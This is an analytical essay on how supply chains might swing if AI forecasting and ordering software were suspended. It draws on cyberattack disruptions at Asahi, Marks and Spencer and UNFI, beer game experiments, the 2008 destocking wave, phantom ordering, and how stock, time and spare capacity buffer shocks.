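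Beer sales were still below normal in December, in the upper 70s, even though the brewery business had electronic ordering back for nearly the whole month. Deliveries remained restricted, and some customers had switched to rival brewers, whose combined beer sales had jumped by 18% in October, according to Jiji Press' *Beer Sales Surge at 3 Japan Brewers in Oct* (2025). A firm planning its fallback would need to check every step from order to delivery, because extra order staff don't help if the warehouse can't keep up.

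### Lost sales at an American distributor

In June 2025, a cyberattack forced United Natural Foods, the main distributor for the American grocery chain Whole Foods, to take down critical online systems for several weeks. The company estimated that it lost $350–400 million in sales (SecurityWeek, *United Natural Foods Projects Up to $400M Sales Hit From June Cyberattack*, 2025), which is almost 5% of its sales in a normal quarter.

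UNFI estimated the pre-tax cost at $65–75 million. Distribution Strategy Group's *UNFI Restores Operations After Cyberattack, Cuts Profit Outlook for Fiscal 2025* (2025) attributes $20 million of this to extra labour, spoilage and inefficiency from working by hand, and $5 million to cybersecurity and legal expenses. The remaining $40–50 million was presumably mostly profit on lost sales.

If so, the orders UNFI couldn't handle cost it at least twice as much as the inefficient handling of the others. Marks and Spencer's food business, by contrast, kept its shelves stocked but wasted food as a result, possibly because it was filling its own shops and could send extra stock without waiting for an order. UNFI had to know what each customer wanted.

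Comparisons with the previous year make the damage look worse than it was. UNFI's sales to conventional grocers fell by almost 13% in the quarter of the attack, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the previous financial year had an extra week, according to Progressive Grocer's *UNFI Revises Fiscal 2025 Outlook Following Cyberattack*. If that week fell in the same quarter, it alone would explain a drop of about 7%.

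### More than a missing forecast

All three companies lost access to much more than their forecasts. In late November, Asahi still couldn't determine its Japanese revenue for the nine months before the attack. It didn't publish its 2025 results until July 2026. Group revenue had fallen by 1.5% and core operating profit by 7.8% (Asahi Group Holdings, 2026).

A firm that suspended an AI forecasting or ordering system would normally keep its stock records, email, warehouse software and list of goods already on order. Its staff could run an order-up-to rule on a spreadsheet, which is hard to do without stock records. For a single firm, a suspension should therefore cost considerably less than a cyberattack of the same length. Of the three companies, Marks and Spencer's food business is the closest match, because its shops stayed open and customers kept buying, so most of its extra costs came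 from decisions about stock.

A long suspension could be harder in one respect. These companies knew their systems would come back, so they could ask people to work overtime and put off other tasks. Marks and Spencer, for example, postponed part of its technology programme. People can't work like that indefinitely, so a firm with no date for the return of its software would have to hire and train staff or buy a simpler system.

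### Surges and surpluses

Sales, profits and waste can't show whether orders oscillated. That would require the orders that Marks and Spencer sent its suppliers each week, or those that Asahi received from shops and wholesalers. The published figures contain two signs of a swing, but neither is a repeated cycle.

Marks and Spencer's shops had less clothing than usual while the systems were down, and the company later had to clear excess seasonal clothing at reduced prices, mainly in the second half of the year. A shop can end up with a surplus like this without any ordering mistake. If the beer game shop had to stop selling for several weeks, the 12 cases already on their way would still arrive. A manager who counted them correctly would order nothing until she had sold the surplus, and her supplier would see orders stop and then start again. A surplus of clothing is more expensive than one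 of beer, because a summer dress delivered in September arrives too late for its season.

The evidence from Asahi comes closer to showing an actual swing in orders. The company blamed November's fall in beer sales partly on a reaction to the surge of orders when shipments resumed in October. The brewery business's revenue for the two months together was in the mid-80s percent of the previous year's, according to Asahi Group Holdings' Japanese-language overview for November (2025), so October was at least several points above that average and November several points below. But Asahi was also restricting shipments of year-end gifts in November, which would have lowered sales even without an earlier surge.

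The figures that followed show no second wave. Asahi's sales of beer and similar drinks were 19% lower than a year earlier in November, 16% lower in December and 11% lower in January, according to Jiji Press, which looks like a gradual recovery. But monthly totals would hide any swings that lasted only a week or two. They also record only what Asahi shipped, so they would not include a second surge in orders that the company could not fill.

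The October surge came from shops and wholesalers, not from Asahi's staff misjudging how much to order. The shops and wholesalers had run short of beer, and some may have doubted that the next delivery would come. Their own ordering systems were presumably working normally.

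## When many firms change their orders at once

When Asahi stopped shipping in the autumn of 2025, its customers could buy beer from somebody else. Bier Reise ’98, a Tokyo bar that had relied on Asahi's Maruefu for 80% of its sales, ran out within a week and switched to other Japanese and imported brands, according to The Star's *Japan cyberattack cripples Asahi operations, lifts rival brewers* (2025). October beer sales rose by as much as 19% at Kirin and by 13% at Sapporo, though they were flat at Suntory, according to Claims Journal's *Asahi’s Cyber Woes See Rivals Tap Further into Japan Beer Market* (2025). (These figures imply a smaller combined gain than the 18% that Jiji Press reported, perhaps because the two counts cover different drinks.)

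The extra orders still strained Asahi's rivals. In mid-October, Suntory announced that it would gradually stop selling 13 of its year-end beer gift sets and keep only five, and Sapporo announced that it would stop delivering ten, according to Jiji Press' *Suntory, Sapporo to Halt Gift Beer Sales after Hack on Asahi* (2025). Both prioritized their regular beers. Asahi's beer sales fell by just under 10% in October. Since Asahi has about 40% of the Japanese market, according to inside.beer's *Japan*, the other brewers could make up that loss by selling about 7% more. If Asahi had sold nothing, they would have had to sell two-thirds more to replace it.

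If every brewer had lost its ordering software in the same week, the bars would have had no unaffected supplier to buy from. Each firm would also have been changing its orders while its customers and suppliers changed theirs.

### How small changes add up

If the shop in the beer game raises its stock target by four cases, it orders eight cases for one week instead of four. Stages that keep their targets fixed pass that order on unchanged.

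Suppose all four stages raise their targets by four cases in the same week, and orders reach the next stage on the same day. The shop orders eight. The wholesaler has to replace those eight and wants four more, so it orders 12. The distributor orders 16, and the factory starts a batch of 20, five times what customers bought. In the standard game, orders take longer to travel, so the increase would reach the factory over several weeks, but it would still total 16 extra cases.

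Cuts add up in the same way, except that orders cannot fall below zero. If all four stages cut their targets by four cases, the shop stops ordering for one week, the wholesaler for two, the distributor for three and the factory for four, even though every stage has judged demand correctly and accounted for its supply line.

Destocking, or reducing stock, can be reactive or active. In reactive destocking, a firm sells less and lets its stock fall in proportion, so it still holds enough for the same number of days' sales. In active destocking, the firm decides to cover fewer days, often because its finance department wants the cash. A warehouse manager would normally destock reactively without asking anyone, while senior managers usually make the decision to destock actively.

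Both kinds can occur together. Imagine a resin maker whose product passes through five other firms on its way to consumers, as an ingredient of paint. Each of the five holds 40 days' sales in stock. Consumers then buy 15% less, and all five firms also decide to hold only 35 days' sales. If the adjustment takes 180 days, the resin maker loses 27 days' worth of its normal sales because consumers buy less, 25 because of active destocking and 26 because of reactive destocking. Its sales fall by 43%. Suppliers closer to the consumer lose less:

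| Firms between the supplier and the consumer | Fall in the supplier's sales over 180 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 43% |

Once the five firms reach their new targets, they go back to buying as much as they sell. The resin maker's sales then rise from 57% of normal to 85%, although consumers are buying no more than before.

### The collapse of 2008

Something like this happened after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. Banks cut back their lending, and firms that needed cash sold goods from stock without replacing them. The consultancy McKinsey observed at the time that when one company cuts its working capital, another company sees cancelled orders. Falling commodity prices gave buyers another reason to wait.

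The resin maker in the example is modelled loosely on DSM NeoResins+, a unit of the Dutch chemical company DSM. Its sales dropped sharply in the last months of 2008, even though the markets for the finished products hadn't yet declined much. Nobody had published reliable figures for stock along the chain, so in January 2009 the unit arranged 50 telephone interviews with distributors, paint producers, parts makers, retailers and others. *Lehman Wave shakes the Chemical industry*, by Peels, Udenio and colleagues, reports that end markets such as construction were 15% lower in 2009 than in 2007, while sales by suppliers far up the chain fell by 30–50%, recovered to around their original level, and then fell again.

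The size of the first fall is close to the 43% in the example. Destocking alone would not explain what followed, because with end markets down by 15%, the suppliers' sales should have recovered only to about 85% of their old level. A recovery to the original level suggests that customers had cut their stock too far and were rebuilding it, and the second fall suggests that they then rebuilt too much. This is closer to a real oscillation than anything in the records from Asahi or Marks and Spencer.

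*Destocking, the bullwhip effect, and the credit crisis* (Udenio, Fransoo and Peels, 2015) tested the explanation with a simulation. The model treats each level of the supply chain as a single stage and includes the chain's structure, its operations and the way people adjust their orders. The shock is a cut in stock targets at every level at once. Udenio, Fransoo and Peels applied the model to four business units of a major chemical company in the Netherlands, each four or five levels away from consumers. They report that it matched the units' sales after the Lehman collapse very well. They also varied the behavioural settings and compared the destocking explanation with an alternative model. The speed at which firms adjusted towards their targets was in line with the speed seen in experiments with people.

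The researchers calibrated the model to the same business units, so a good match shows only that synchronised destocking could have produced the swings. Other causes may have contributed. The working-paper version, by Udenio, Fransoo and Peels (2013), also reports that the model predicted later sales, which is a harder test. *Responding to the Lehman Wave*, an earlier paper based on DSM's sales, describes the result as a giant damped wave. Each cycle took roughly 12 to 18 months, compared with 21 weeks in Sterman's beer games.

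The electronics industry had a similar experience. *Propagation of Cascades in Complex Networks* (2011) quotes Morris Chang, then chairman of the chipmaker TSMC, on the collapse in semiconductor orders: "Usually the guy at the rearmost end suffers the most."

But firms responded in different ways. A later study by Udenio, Fransoo and Kai Hoberg covered 1,263 manufacturers between 2005 and 2011. According to Kühne Logistics University's *How to avoid US$106bn excess inventories in the next economic crisis*, some cut their stock far below its pre-crisis level, others reduced it in line with sales, and many let it build up. Average stock, measured in days of sales, peaked about a year after the crisis began.

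This doesn't rule out destocking. If a firm has 40 days' sales in stock and its sales fall by 30%, the same goods will last 57 days, and deliveries ordered earlier will keep arriving. Its measured stock can therefore rise while it is trying to destock. But the figures suggest that "synchronised" is too strong for manufacturing as a whole. The press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft (2018) also suggests that firms with enough cash could accept a build-up, so the pressure to destock was uneven.

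A firm's position in the supply chain also mattered. *Inventory management and the bullwhip effect during the 2007-2009 recession* (2010) used monthly figures for American manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers, and found that wholesalers reacted late and drastically, while retailers reacted quickly and more conservatively. This fits Bray and Mendelson's finding that retailers as a group had no significant bullwhip effect. A supplier selling through wholesalers might therefore face a large cut in orders with little warning.

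### Orders that nobody needs

A recovery can also cause problems. When demand revived in 2010 and 2011, firms ordered enough to cover higher sales and refill their warehouses, but their suppliers had cut capacity during the downturn. Harvard Business Review's *China's Slowdown* (2018) describes how lead times then grow and suppliers begin to ration. Buyers start to place phantom orders, which exceed their real needs, when suppliers ration.

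The earlier distributor shares 60 cases in proportion to orders among three wholesalers that want 40 each. If two of them order 40, the third has to order 160 to get its full 40, because 160 is two-thirds of the new total of 240. If it can cancel whatever it doesn't need, the padding costs it nothing. The other two now get only ten cases each, so they pad their orders too. No amount of padding can get all three their 40 cases, so the orders have no natural limit.

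Suppose the three wholesalers settle on ordering 80 cases a week each during a three-week shortage, and their customers are willing to wait. Each wholesaler needs 40 cases a week but still gets only 20, so by the end the three are short 180 cases in total. But the distributor has recorded 540 unfilled cases. If it buys 540 to clear them, the wholesalers will take 180 and cancel the other 360. The distributor will be left with three weeks' worth of normal sales and may order nothing until it has sold them.

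Shoppers can set off the same sequence. In April 2020, during the pandemic panic buying, UT News' *Consumers Aren't the Only Ones Who Need to Ration* (2020) predicted that people would eventually find they had enough pasta and stop buying. Supermarkets would then cut their orders, so distributors would cut theirs, and factories that had been running overtime might have to lay off workers.

Buyers can also pad orders when they have no rival. Dogan and Sterman's *When Less Leads to More* describes how a buyer's estimate of the lead time can lead it to order more, which raises the estimate again. Suppose a shop estimates the wait by dividing the cases it has on order by the cases it receives each week. With 16 on order and four arriving, it estimates four weeks. If only two arrive, the estimate jumps to eight weeks, so the shop decides it needs 4 × 8 = 32 cases on order to keep receiving four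 a week. If only two arrive again once it has 32 on order, the estimate becomes 16 weeks and the shop wants 64. The shop's larger order has made the wait look longer, though the supplier may be no slower than before.

Dogan and Sterman looked for this pattern in the decisions of 240 people who played the beer game with constant, known demand. For most players, adding the feedback to Sterman's ordering rule didn't improve the fit. But for 11 players whose decisions the original rule explained poorly, it raised the average share of variation explained from 24% to 56%.

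These players gained nothing by hoarding, because nobody else was competing for their supplier's beer. Yet Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, found significant hoarding and phantom ordering by about 20% of players, who raised their targets when deliveries faltered. *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, by Sterman, reports that 22% placed orders of over 100 cases, more than 25 times the customer demand of four. Sterman and Dogan speculate that stress triggers an old instinct to hoard, but the experiment didn't test that.

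Most people in the game did not behave this way, but a chain has several decision makers. If 22% of players were prone to such orders and teams were formed at random, about 63% of four-person teams would include at least one such player. The true figure may be lower, because one player's huge order can provoke a teammate's, which would concentrate such orders in fewer teams.

### A run on the warehouse

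There is little evidence from real firms. Sterman and Dogan say that phantom orders played a major role in the collapse of the technology bubble in 2001. But *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) checked the sources behind the best-known cases, including Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola and Cisco, and found no hard evidence in any of them. For Cisco, it traced the claim to a single quotation from an executive who knew about duplicate orders but not how many there were.

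Bray and colleagues then looked for the behaviour in a Chinese supermarket chain, where one warehouse in Shanghai supplied 73 large stores. They had daily records from April 2011 to December 2014 for 123 items, including detergent, drinks and toilet paper. The warehouse filled orders in the sequence it received them and nearly always sent either the full amount or nothing, so a store had no reason to order more than it wanted. It did have a reason to order sooner, because the warehouse filled 95% of orders when its stock of an item was at ordinary levels but only 36% when stock was in the lowest tenth of its range.

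When the warehouse was that low, the chance that a store would order an item on a given day rose by about a third, from 9.6% to 12.8%. The increase remained after Bray and colleagues allowed for sales, prices and the store's own stock. The stores all belonged to the same company, but two store managers confirmed in interviews that their staff ordered early to protect their own stores from shortages, and the managers considered this part of the job.

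Bray and colleagues compare this to a run on a bank, and a simplified version of their model shows why it can happen suddenly. Ten shops each keep one case and reorder whenever they sell it. If they could never reorder, each would want three. While the warehouse holds more than 20 cases, the shops order as usual. When its stock falls to 20, each shop orders two more, which empties the warehouse. Real stores reacted much more mildly, no doubt partly because more deliveries were due at the warehouse.

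Bray and colleagues estimated that the runs increased the bullwhip effect by a moderate 6–19%, depending on how it is measured. Batch ordering accounted for most of the rest of the effect. They simulated what the stores would have ordered if they couldn't see the warehouse's stock, and they propose hiding that stock as a remedy. This seems to conflict with Croson and Donohue's finding that a chart of everyone's stock steadied the top of the chain. But in their game the main benefit came from suppliers seeing their customers' stock, and nobody had to compete for supplies. In a suspension, it may be worth protecting the data that comes from stores, but showing buyers the warehouse's stock could do harm if they were already nervous.

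Each morning, software at these stores recommended an order quantity for every product, using recent sales and nine other variables, and staff changed about 10% of the orders. The software did not use warehouse stock levels, but staff could see them on the same screen, so the extra orders presumably came from the staff. If so, removing the software would leave all the ordering to the people who had been hoarding. More advanced software might hoard too, if its developers gave it data on the supplier's stock and rewarded it for keeping shelves full.

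### From the credit crisis to a suspension

If AI forecasting were generally suspended, many firms would revise their stock targets within a few weeks and for the same reason, as they did in the credit crisis. These revisions would not cancel out at a shared supplier the way unrelated mistakes tend to. The chain can also start swinging without a change in consumer demand. Fransoo and Udenio, in *Supply chain dynamics after the credit crisis*, report a mathematical analysis that produces a significant bullwhip effect under this condition.

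Rowley, Currie and colleagues report in *Consumer Behaviour and Sales Forecast Accuracy* that after the Lehman collapse many companies were turning off automated forecasting systems and relying on analysts to predict bookings. The evidence is anecdotal, comes from a British society for revenue management (the practice of adjusting prices and availability to expected bookings), and has little to do with stock. The companies turned the systems off because the forecasts had already failed, so even good records would not separate the effect of turning them off from the effect of the crisis.

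A suspension would differ in other ways. Consumers could keep buying and banks could keep lending as before. Orders would also probably rise at first, because managers who trust their forecasts less will want more stock. A few firms might order less instead. In Joo and colleagues' experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet's chain held too much stock, and a simple rule would have reduced it.

Tmall's figures give a rough idea of the possible size of the surge in orders. Its older systems needed about two days' more stock of domestic products than its new network. If five firms in a row each added two days' sales to their stock in the same month, a supplier above them would receive ten extra days' worth of orders, an increase of a third. If only the firm nearest the consumer used such software, the increase would be about 7%. The lower figure is more realistic for now, because probably few chains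 have five firms in a row that rely on AI for their orders. Firms that fell back on hurried manual work could want much more than two extra days' stock.

The direction of the change in orders matters because a factory can stop production for a month but usually can't double it. In 2008 the shock first created a surplus of goods and capacity, and suppliers had to ration only later, during the recovery. After a suspension, firms would all try to build up stock from the start. If suppliers couldn't keep up, they might have to ration within weeks, and buyers already unsure of their forecasts might pad their orders. Once those buyers had enough stock, they would cancel the excess, and orders would drop below sales. The need for cash would restrain some buyers, since they would have to pay for extra stock without a fall in sales to release the money.

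The size of such a bubble would depend partly on the suppliers. *When Do Minor Shortages Inflate to Great Bubbles?* (Goncalves, 2002) finds that the bubble is smaller when a supplier can add capacity quickly. It is also smaller when retailers are slow to notice that deliveries are taking longer, so a buyer who checks delivery times once a month may do less damage than one who checks every morning.

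## How stock, time and spare capacity absorb the shock

A buffer is a reserve that lets a firm absorb a disturbance without passing it on. A supplier's spare capacity is one kind, and extra stock is another. A buyer with plenty of stock has less reason to place phantom orders. Before a suspension, a firm would have to decide which buffers to build and how early to start.

### Four kinds of buffer

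Safety stock protects against uncertain customer demand and unreliable deliveries. Suppose weekly sales at the beer game shop average four cases with a standard deviation of two, and each week's sales are independent of the last. Over the four weeks that an order takes to arrive, the standard deviation of total sales is 2 × √4 = 4 cases. If sales are roughly normally distributed, the shop needs 1.645 × 4 ≈ 6.6 extra cases to avoid running out in 95% of weeks. If it switches to a worse forecasting method that raises its typical weekly error from two cases to three, it needs about 9.9 extra cases.

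Coordination stock protects against partners' unpredictable orders. Croson and colleagues introduced the term because the uncertainty in their game came entirely from the players. Coordination stock has no formula comparable to the one for safety stock, since nobody knows the distribution of a nervous wholesaler's orders. The same goods serve as both kinds of stock, so a shop that has used up its reserve in a busy week has nothing left to cover a late delivery caused by a partner's mistake.

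A time buffer gives a firm longer to respond. A supplier that can deliver in three weeks might promise four and keep the spare week for problems. But extending the promised time during a suspension would be risky. If the shop's wait rises from four weeks to five, its target rises from 16 cases to 20, so it immediately orders four extra cases.

The software can also leave a stored plan, a schedule of orders that staff follow while they prepare the fallback. Suppose the plan orders four cases a week for four weeks. The shop doesn't adjust its orders to sales during that time, so its stock has to cover eight weeks of variation in sales before the first corrected order arrives, instead of the usual four. The safety stock it needs rises from 6.6 cases to 1.645 × 2 × √8 ≈ 9.3. Fewer than three extra cases would give the firm four weeks to train people and check its records, while its suppliers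 received steady orders. But the plan works only if average sales stay the same. If they rose to six cases a week at the start, the shop would be 16 cases behind when the first corrected order arrived, compared with eight if the manager had reacted at once.

Spare capacity is the people and machines a firm can call on when needed. Marks and Spencer and Asahi had to find it among their existing staff after their cyberattacks. If 1,000 orders are waiting to be placed and 250 more arrive each day, buyers who can place 260 a day need 100 working days to clear the queue, while those who can place 300 need only 20. Unlike stock, trained staff can work on whichever product has a problem, but the firm has to pay them in quiet weeks too.

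Any buffer has to last until somebody makes a decision and it takes effect. Nordqvist (2026), in *Why a supply-chain backup plan can fail when disruption strikes*, reports a survey of more than 1,400 managers by BSI, the British standards organisation. Only 27% said they could act on the day of a disruption, and 44% said that slow or unclear approval processes prevented decisions. At a firm with slow approvals, a few days' stock might run out before anyone had approved the fallback.

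### Twelve extra cases

Croson and colleagues tested coordination stock in a fourth version of their game, with 40 new players in ten teams. The only rule change from the baseline was that each stage started with 12 cases in stock instead of none. In theory, the best amount of stock was still zero. They chose 12 because it is the beer game's traditional starting stock, and they thought it was probably more than the players needed.

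| | Baseline | 12 cases each | Baseline, all teams | 12 cases each, all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of orders | 15.7 | 3.8 | 20.9 | 4.4 |
| Median team cost | $9,151 | $1,890 | $13,105 | $2,840 |
| Average team cost | $10,771 | $2,157 | $202,646 | $14,101 |
| Cases where a stage's orders varied more than its customer's | 79% | 62% | 80% | 63% |

The first two columns exclude teams with extreme orders. Among the remaining teams, the stock reduced the typical swing by about three-quarters and the median cost by 79%. Orders still tended to become more variable further up the chain, but the evidence was weak, since 62% is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

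Holding 12 cases at all four stages for the full 48 weeks would cost $1,152. The extra stock cost little compared with the swings it seems to have prevented, at least in the beer game, where a case of backlog costs twice as much as a case in stock.

Excluding extreme teams affects the results more here than in the other versions. The researchers used a statistical test to flag players whose orders varied far more than those of others in the same role, and dropped any team with at least two such players. This removed three of the ten teams with extra stock and two of the ten baseline teams. With all teams included, the fall in order variability is still statistically significant, but the fall in median cost is not at the usual 5% level. The averages imply that the three excluded teams with extra stock spent about $42,000 each, roughly 20 times as much as the others. A stock of twelve cases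 may protect a stage from a partner's ordinary mistakes, but it is too small to absorb an order for hundreds.

Croson and colleagues propose two main explanations for the improvement. The first is mechanical. A stage with stock can fill an unexpectedly large order at once, so a customer trying to restock doesn't face a longer wait. Players who want a reserve also already have one, so they don't need to place the extra orders that caused some of the early trouble in the baseline.

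The second explanation is that players with stock react more calmly. Their median correction rate, α, was 0.26, compared with 0.47 in the baseline. The researchers compare them to drivers who have left a large gap and can ease off the accelerator when the car ahead slows, while drivers following closely have to brake hard. The median supply-line weight, β, was also higher, at 0.24 compared with 0.08. For a single shop with a reliable supplier and a four-week wait, these medians would make each peak in stock exceed the target by only about 5% as much as the previous peak did, compared with 84% in the baseline.

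The first explanation has better support. The difference in α was only marginally significant, the difference in β was not significant, and the people in this version may have been calmer to begin with. If the second explanation is right, a buffer would improve people's decisions during a suspension as well as absorb their mistakes.

The extra stock didn't help players predict their partners' orders. A wholesaler with 12 cases in reserve still doesn't know whether the next order will be for four cases or 20. If the retailer orders eight a week, she can cover the extra four for three weeks. After that, unless larger deliveries have started to arrive, she is in the same position as a baseline player. A published ordering rule would reduce her uncertainty and stock would give her time to cope with the rest, but the experiment didn't combine the two.

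### The stock has to come from somewhere

The players received their 12 cases without having to order them. Real firms would have to order theirs, and the disruption to their suppliers would depend on how quickly they did so.

The table uses the earlier example in which all four stages add one week's sales to their stock, so the factory has to produce 16 extra cases. It shows weekly orders during the build-up, assuming the stages spread their purchases evenly and ignoring the delays between them. Normal orders are four cases a week throughout.

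| Time taken | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Increase in factory output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 100% |
| 13 weeks | 4.3 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 31% |
| 26 weeks | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 15% |
| 52 weeks | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 8% |

The proportional increase in the factory's output is the number of stages multiplied by the weeks of stock each one adds, divided by the number of weeks they take to add it. To build the experiment's buffer of three weeks' sales at each of four stages, the factory would have to brew an extra 12 weeks' worth of beer. Even spread over a year, that would raise its output by 23%.

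The end of the build-up is a second shock. In the four-week version, the factory's orders halve as soon as the buffers are full. In the 26-week version, they fall by about 13%, which the brewery might manage by cutting overtime.

Manufacturers went through something similar in 2026, after war in the Middle East raised fears of shortages. GEP, a procurement software and consulting company, produces an index of supply chain pressure from surveys of purchasing managers. The index rose from 0.57 in March to 1.64 in April, its highest level since October 2022. Firms were building safety stocks at the fastest rate in three years, which, according to GEP, pushed purchasing to its strongest level in more than four years and increased the pressure on suppliers. Reports of shortages reached their highest level since November 2022. The war disrupted supplies directly, so stockpiling can't fully explain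 the pressure and shortages, but it came when suppliers were already struggling.

The second half of the pattern, a slowdown in purchasing, may follow in 2027. EconoTimes' *GEP Says October Stockpiling Could Slow Factory Purchasing in 2027* (2026) reports that precautionary stockpiling in North America and Europe rose again in October, and that a GEP consulting executive warned purchasing could slow once firms had built their stocks.

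Firms would therefore do best to build their buffers slowly, before anyone expects a suspension. Once they expect one by a particular date, they all have a reason to buy in the same few weeks. American importers did this before the tariffs of April 2025. According to the Canadian bank RBC, inventories rose by $172 billion in the first quarter, after adjusting for inflation, and firms ran them down in the following quarters. Apart from the recovery from the pandemic, this was the largest increase in records since the 1940s. Firms had a stronger motive to stock up before the tariffs than they would before a suspension, because every item they bought early was cheaper. But a firm that expected its suppliers to become unreliable would also have a good reason to buy early.

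### Where to hold stock and what it costs

All four stages in the experiment had the same buffer, so the results don't show which stage's buffer helped most. A central warehouse can usually protect a group of shops with less stock than they would need separately. If 20 shops each hold 6.6 cases of safety stock, they hold about 132 in total. If their sales are independent, high sales at one shop partly offset low sales at another, so a shared reserve of about 29 cases gives the same protection, as long as the shops can draw on it immediately.

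A suspension could reduce this advantage, because the shops might all misjudge demand in the same direction. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, the shared reserve would need to hold about 95 cases. Shops also need some stock of their own while they wait for the truck. And if they saw the central reserve shrinking, they might rush to order from it, as the Chinese supermarkets in Bray and colleagues' study did.

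Finished goods held near the customer help protect sales but commit the firm to a particular product in a particular place. A brewery that keeps extra malt and hops, or a phone maker that keeps extra components, can decide later what to make and where to send it, as long as it has the capacity to finish the goods in time.

Wherever the stock is, it protects suppliers only if its owner lets it fall for a while. Suppose a wholesaler with a full reserve receives an order for eight cases instead of four, and ships all eight. If she follows the order-up-to rule, she immediately orders eight from the distributor, who sees the whole jump in demand. If she replaces only a quarter of the missing stock each week, she orders five cases, then 4.75, and the distributor sees only a small rise. Croson and colleagues' players with extra stock had a median α close to a quarter, which may be one reason their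 chains were steadier.

The main cost of a buffer is the money tied up in it. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that SIG, a Swiss packaging company, increased its inventory by about €80 million in the first half of 2026, partly as a deliberate reserve. At an assumed financing cost of 6% a year, the extra stock would cost €4.8 million annually before storage and insurance. At the same rate, keeping the 350 million yuan of stock that its ordering network made unnecessary would have cost Alibaba about 21 million yuan a year. A firm could treat that expense as insurance against losing the software, but keeping the stock would give up much of the software's benefit.

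### Goods that spoil and services

Stock is a poor buffer for anything that loses value quickly. A shop can't hold a week's supply of sandwiches that last three days. Extra stock may also be too expensive when holding an item costs more than making a customer wait for it, even if the stock would steady the chain. Croson and colleagues suggest this may be true of perishable goods, customised goods and versions of a product that customers seldom order.

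Shops' normal stock levels reflect some of these limits. At the end of March 2026, American food and drink stores held stock worth 0.76 months of sales, compared with 2.09 months for clothing stores, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Manufacturing and Trade Inventories and Sales, March 2026* (2026). The food figure includes tins and frozen goods, so stocks of fresh food must be much lower. Clothing keeps longer, but it can also lose value within months, as Marks and Spencer's unsold seasonal clothing did.

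Services can't be stored. An empty hospital bed on Monday night doesn't give the hospital an extra bed on Tuesday. A hospital can stockpile gloves and medicines, but it can absorb a shock to its beds, operating theatres and scanners only by keeping some capacity free or making patients wait.

Waiting times grow quickly when there is little spare capacity. In the simplest queueing model, patients arrive at random for a single scanner and scan lengths vary randomly. The average wait is the average scan time multiplied by u/(1 − u), where u is the share of the time the scanner is in use. If scans average 30 minutes and the scanner is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is 9 × 30 minutes, or 4.5 hours. Suppose the hospital then loses its scheduling software, and each scan takes 5% longer because of mistakes and late arrivals. The scanner is now busy 94.5% of the time, and the average wait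 doubles to about nine hours. If the scanner had been busy only 70% of the time at the start, the same slowdown would have raised the average wait from 70 minutes to about 87.

This formula suggests that a service running close to full capacity could suffer badly from a small loss of efficiency, although waits in real hospitals would not follow it exactly because they use appointments and move urgent cases to the front. Spare capacity would have to be in place beforehand, because a hospital can't train radiographers in a few weeks.

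### Whether firms keep their buffers

A buffer looks like a surplus to somebody who doesn't know why it is there. If the manager of the beer game shop inherits 12 extra cases and a target of 16, she orders nothing for three weeks under the order-up-to rule. If all four stages do the same, the factory has to cut its output by a total of 48 cases, or 12 weeks' normal production. Before they ran their experiment, Croson and colleagues thought players might try to reduce their stock, forget their supply line and end up with larger swings than in the baseline. The typical team didn't, but the players hadn't been told that 16 was the best target.

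Including the buffer in the target solves this. With a target of 28, the same shop keeps its 12 cases and orders four a week. The fallback needs this higher target too, or staff who follow it correctly will run down the buffer in the first weeks of the suspension.

Senior managers might not leave such a target alone, judging by what firms did after the pandemic. The American inventory-to-sales ratio, which measures stock in months of sales, reached a record low of 1.24 in October 2021 (Moeller, *U.S. Business Inventories & Sales Advance in February*) and had recovered to 1.39 by March 2023 (Haver Analytics, *U.S. Business Inventories Down Slightly in March, but Mixed by Distributor*). Some companies had already decided by September 2022 that they had too much stock. *Pack It In* (Rogers, 2022) found that corporate inventories had rapidly gone from inadequate to at or above their pre-pandemic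 levels, and that companies were using discounts and other methods to reduce them.

Consulting Magazine (2025) reported that by November 2025 firms were stockpiling very little and preferred lean inventories. The war then changed their plans. In an August 2026 BSI survey, 81% of supply chain professionals said their businesses were building strategic stocks or were about to, according to Occhino.

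Yet American stocks have fallen relative to sales. The ratio was 1.33 in September 2026, down from 1.42 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Sales Outpace Business Inventory Growth in September* (2026). Firms held 5.1% more stock by value, but their sales had risen by 12.5%. Wholesalers' stocks fell further, from 1.34 months of sales to 1.21, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Wholesalers' Inventories Rose in September* (2026). (The Census Bureau revised its retail and wholesale figures in the autumn, so these ratios aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.)

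The survey and the sales data don't necessarily conflict. Firms can build up stock and still have less of it relative to sales if they sell more than they expected. The figures also aren't adjusted for inflation. When prices rise quickly, sales reflect the new prices while some stock is still valued at the old ones, so some of the fall in the ratio may be due to prices rather than quantities. Still, the data give no sign that American firms as a whole now hold the larger buffers that so many say they want.

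SIG hasn't committed itself to keeping its extra stock either. When analysts asked whether the increase was permanent, Ann-Kristin Erkens, then its finance chief, said that this depended on how volatile markets remained, and that the company could reduce the stock by the end of the year or leave it as it was. That policy is reasonable for a single company, but if most firms follow it, their buffers will be smallest after a long calm period, even though such periods give them the most time to build stock cheaply.

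## Staged and abrupt suspension compared

An abrupt suspension stops the whole system everywhere at once, while a staged suspension withdraws it in steps. Even a firm with thin buffers can reduce the disruption by staging the suspension. Staging can make the swings in orders much smaller, but only if the fallback would stabilize on its own.

### Ways to divide a withdrawal

Staging a suspension by product protects only the suppliers whose business is spread across the steps. If a grocer took tinned food off its ordering software in January and drinks in March, a haulier that carries both would see two small disturbances instead of one large one. But a cannery that sells the grocer only tinned food would still face the full disturbance in January.

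Staging by region has the same limit, and a second one if the regions share a warehouse. When managers in the north raise their stock targets while software still manages stock in the south, the north's extra orders can leave the south short.

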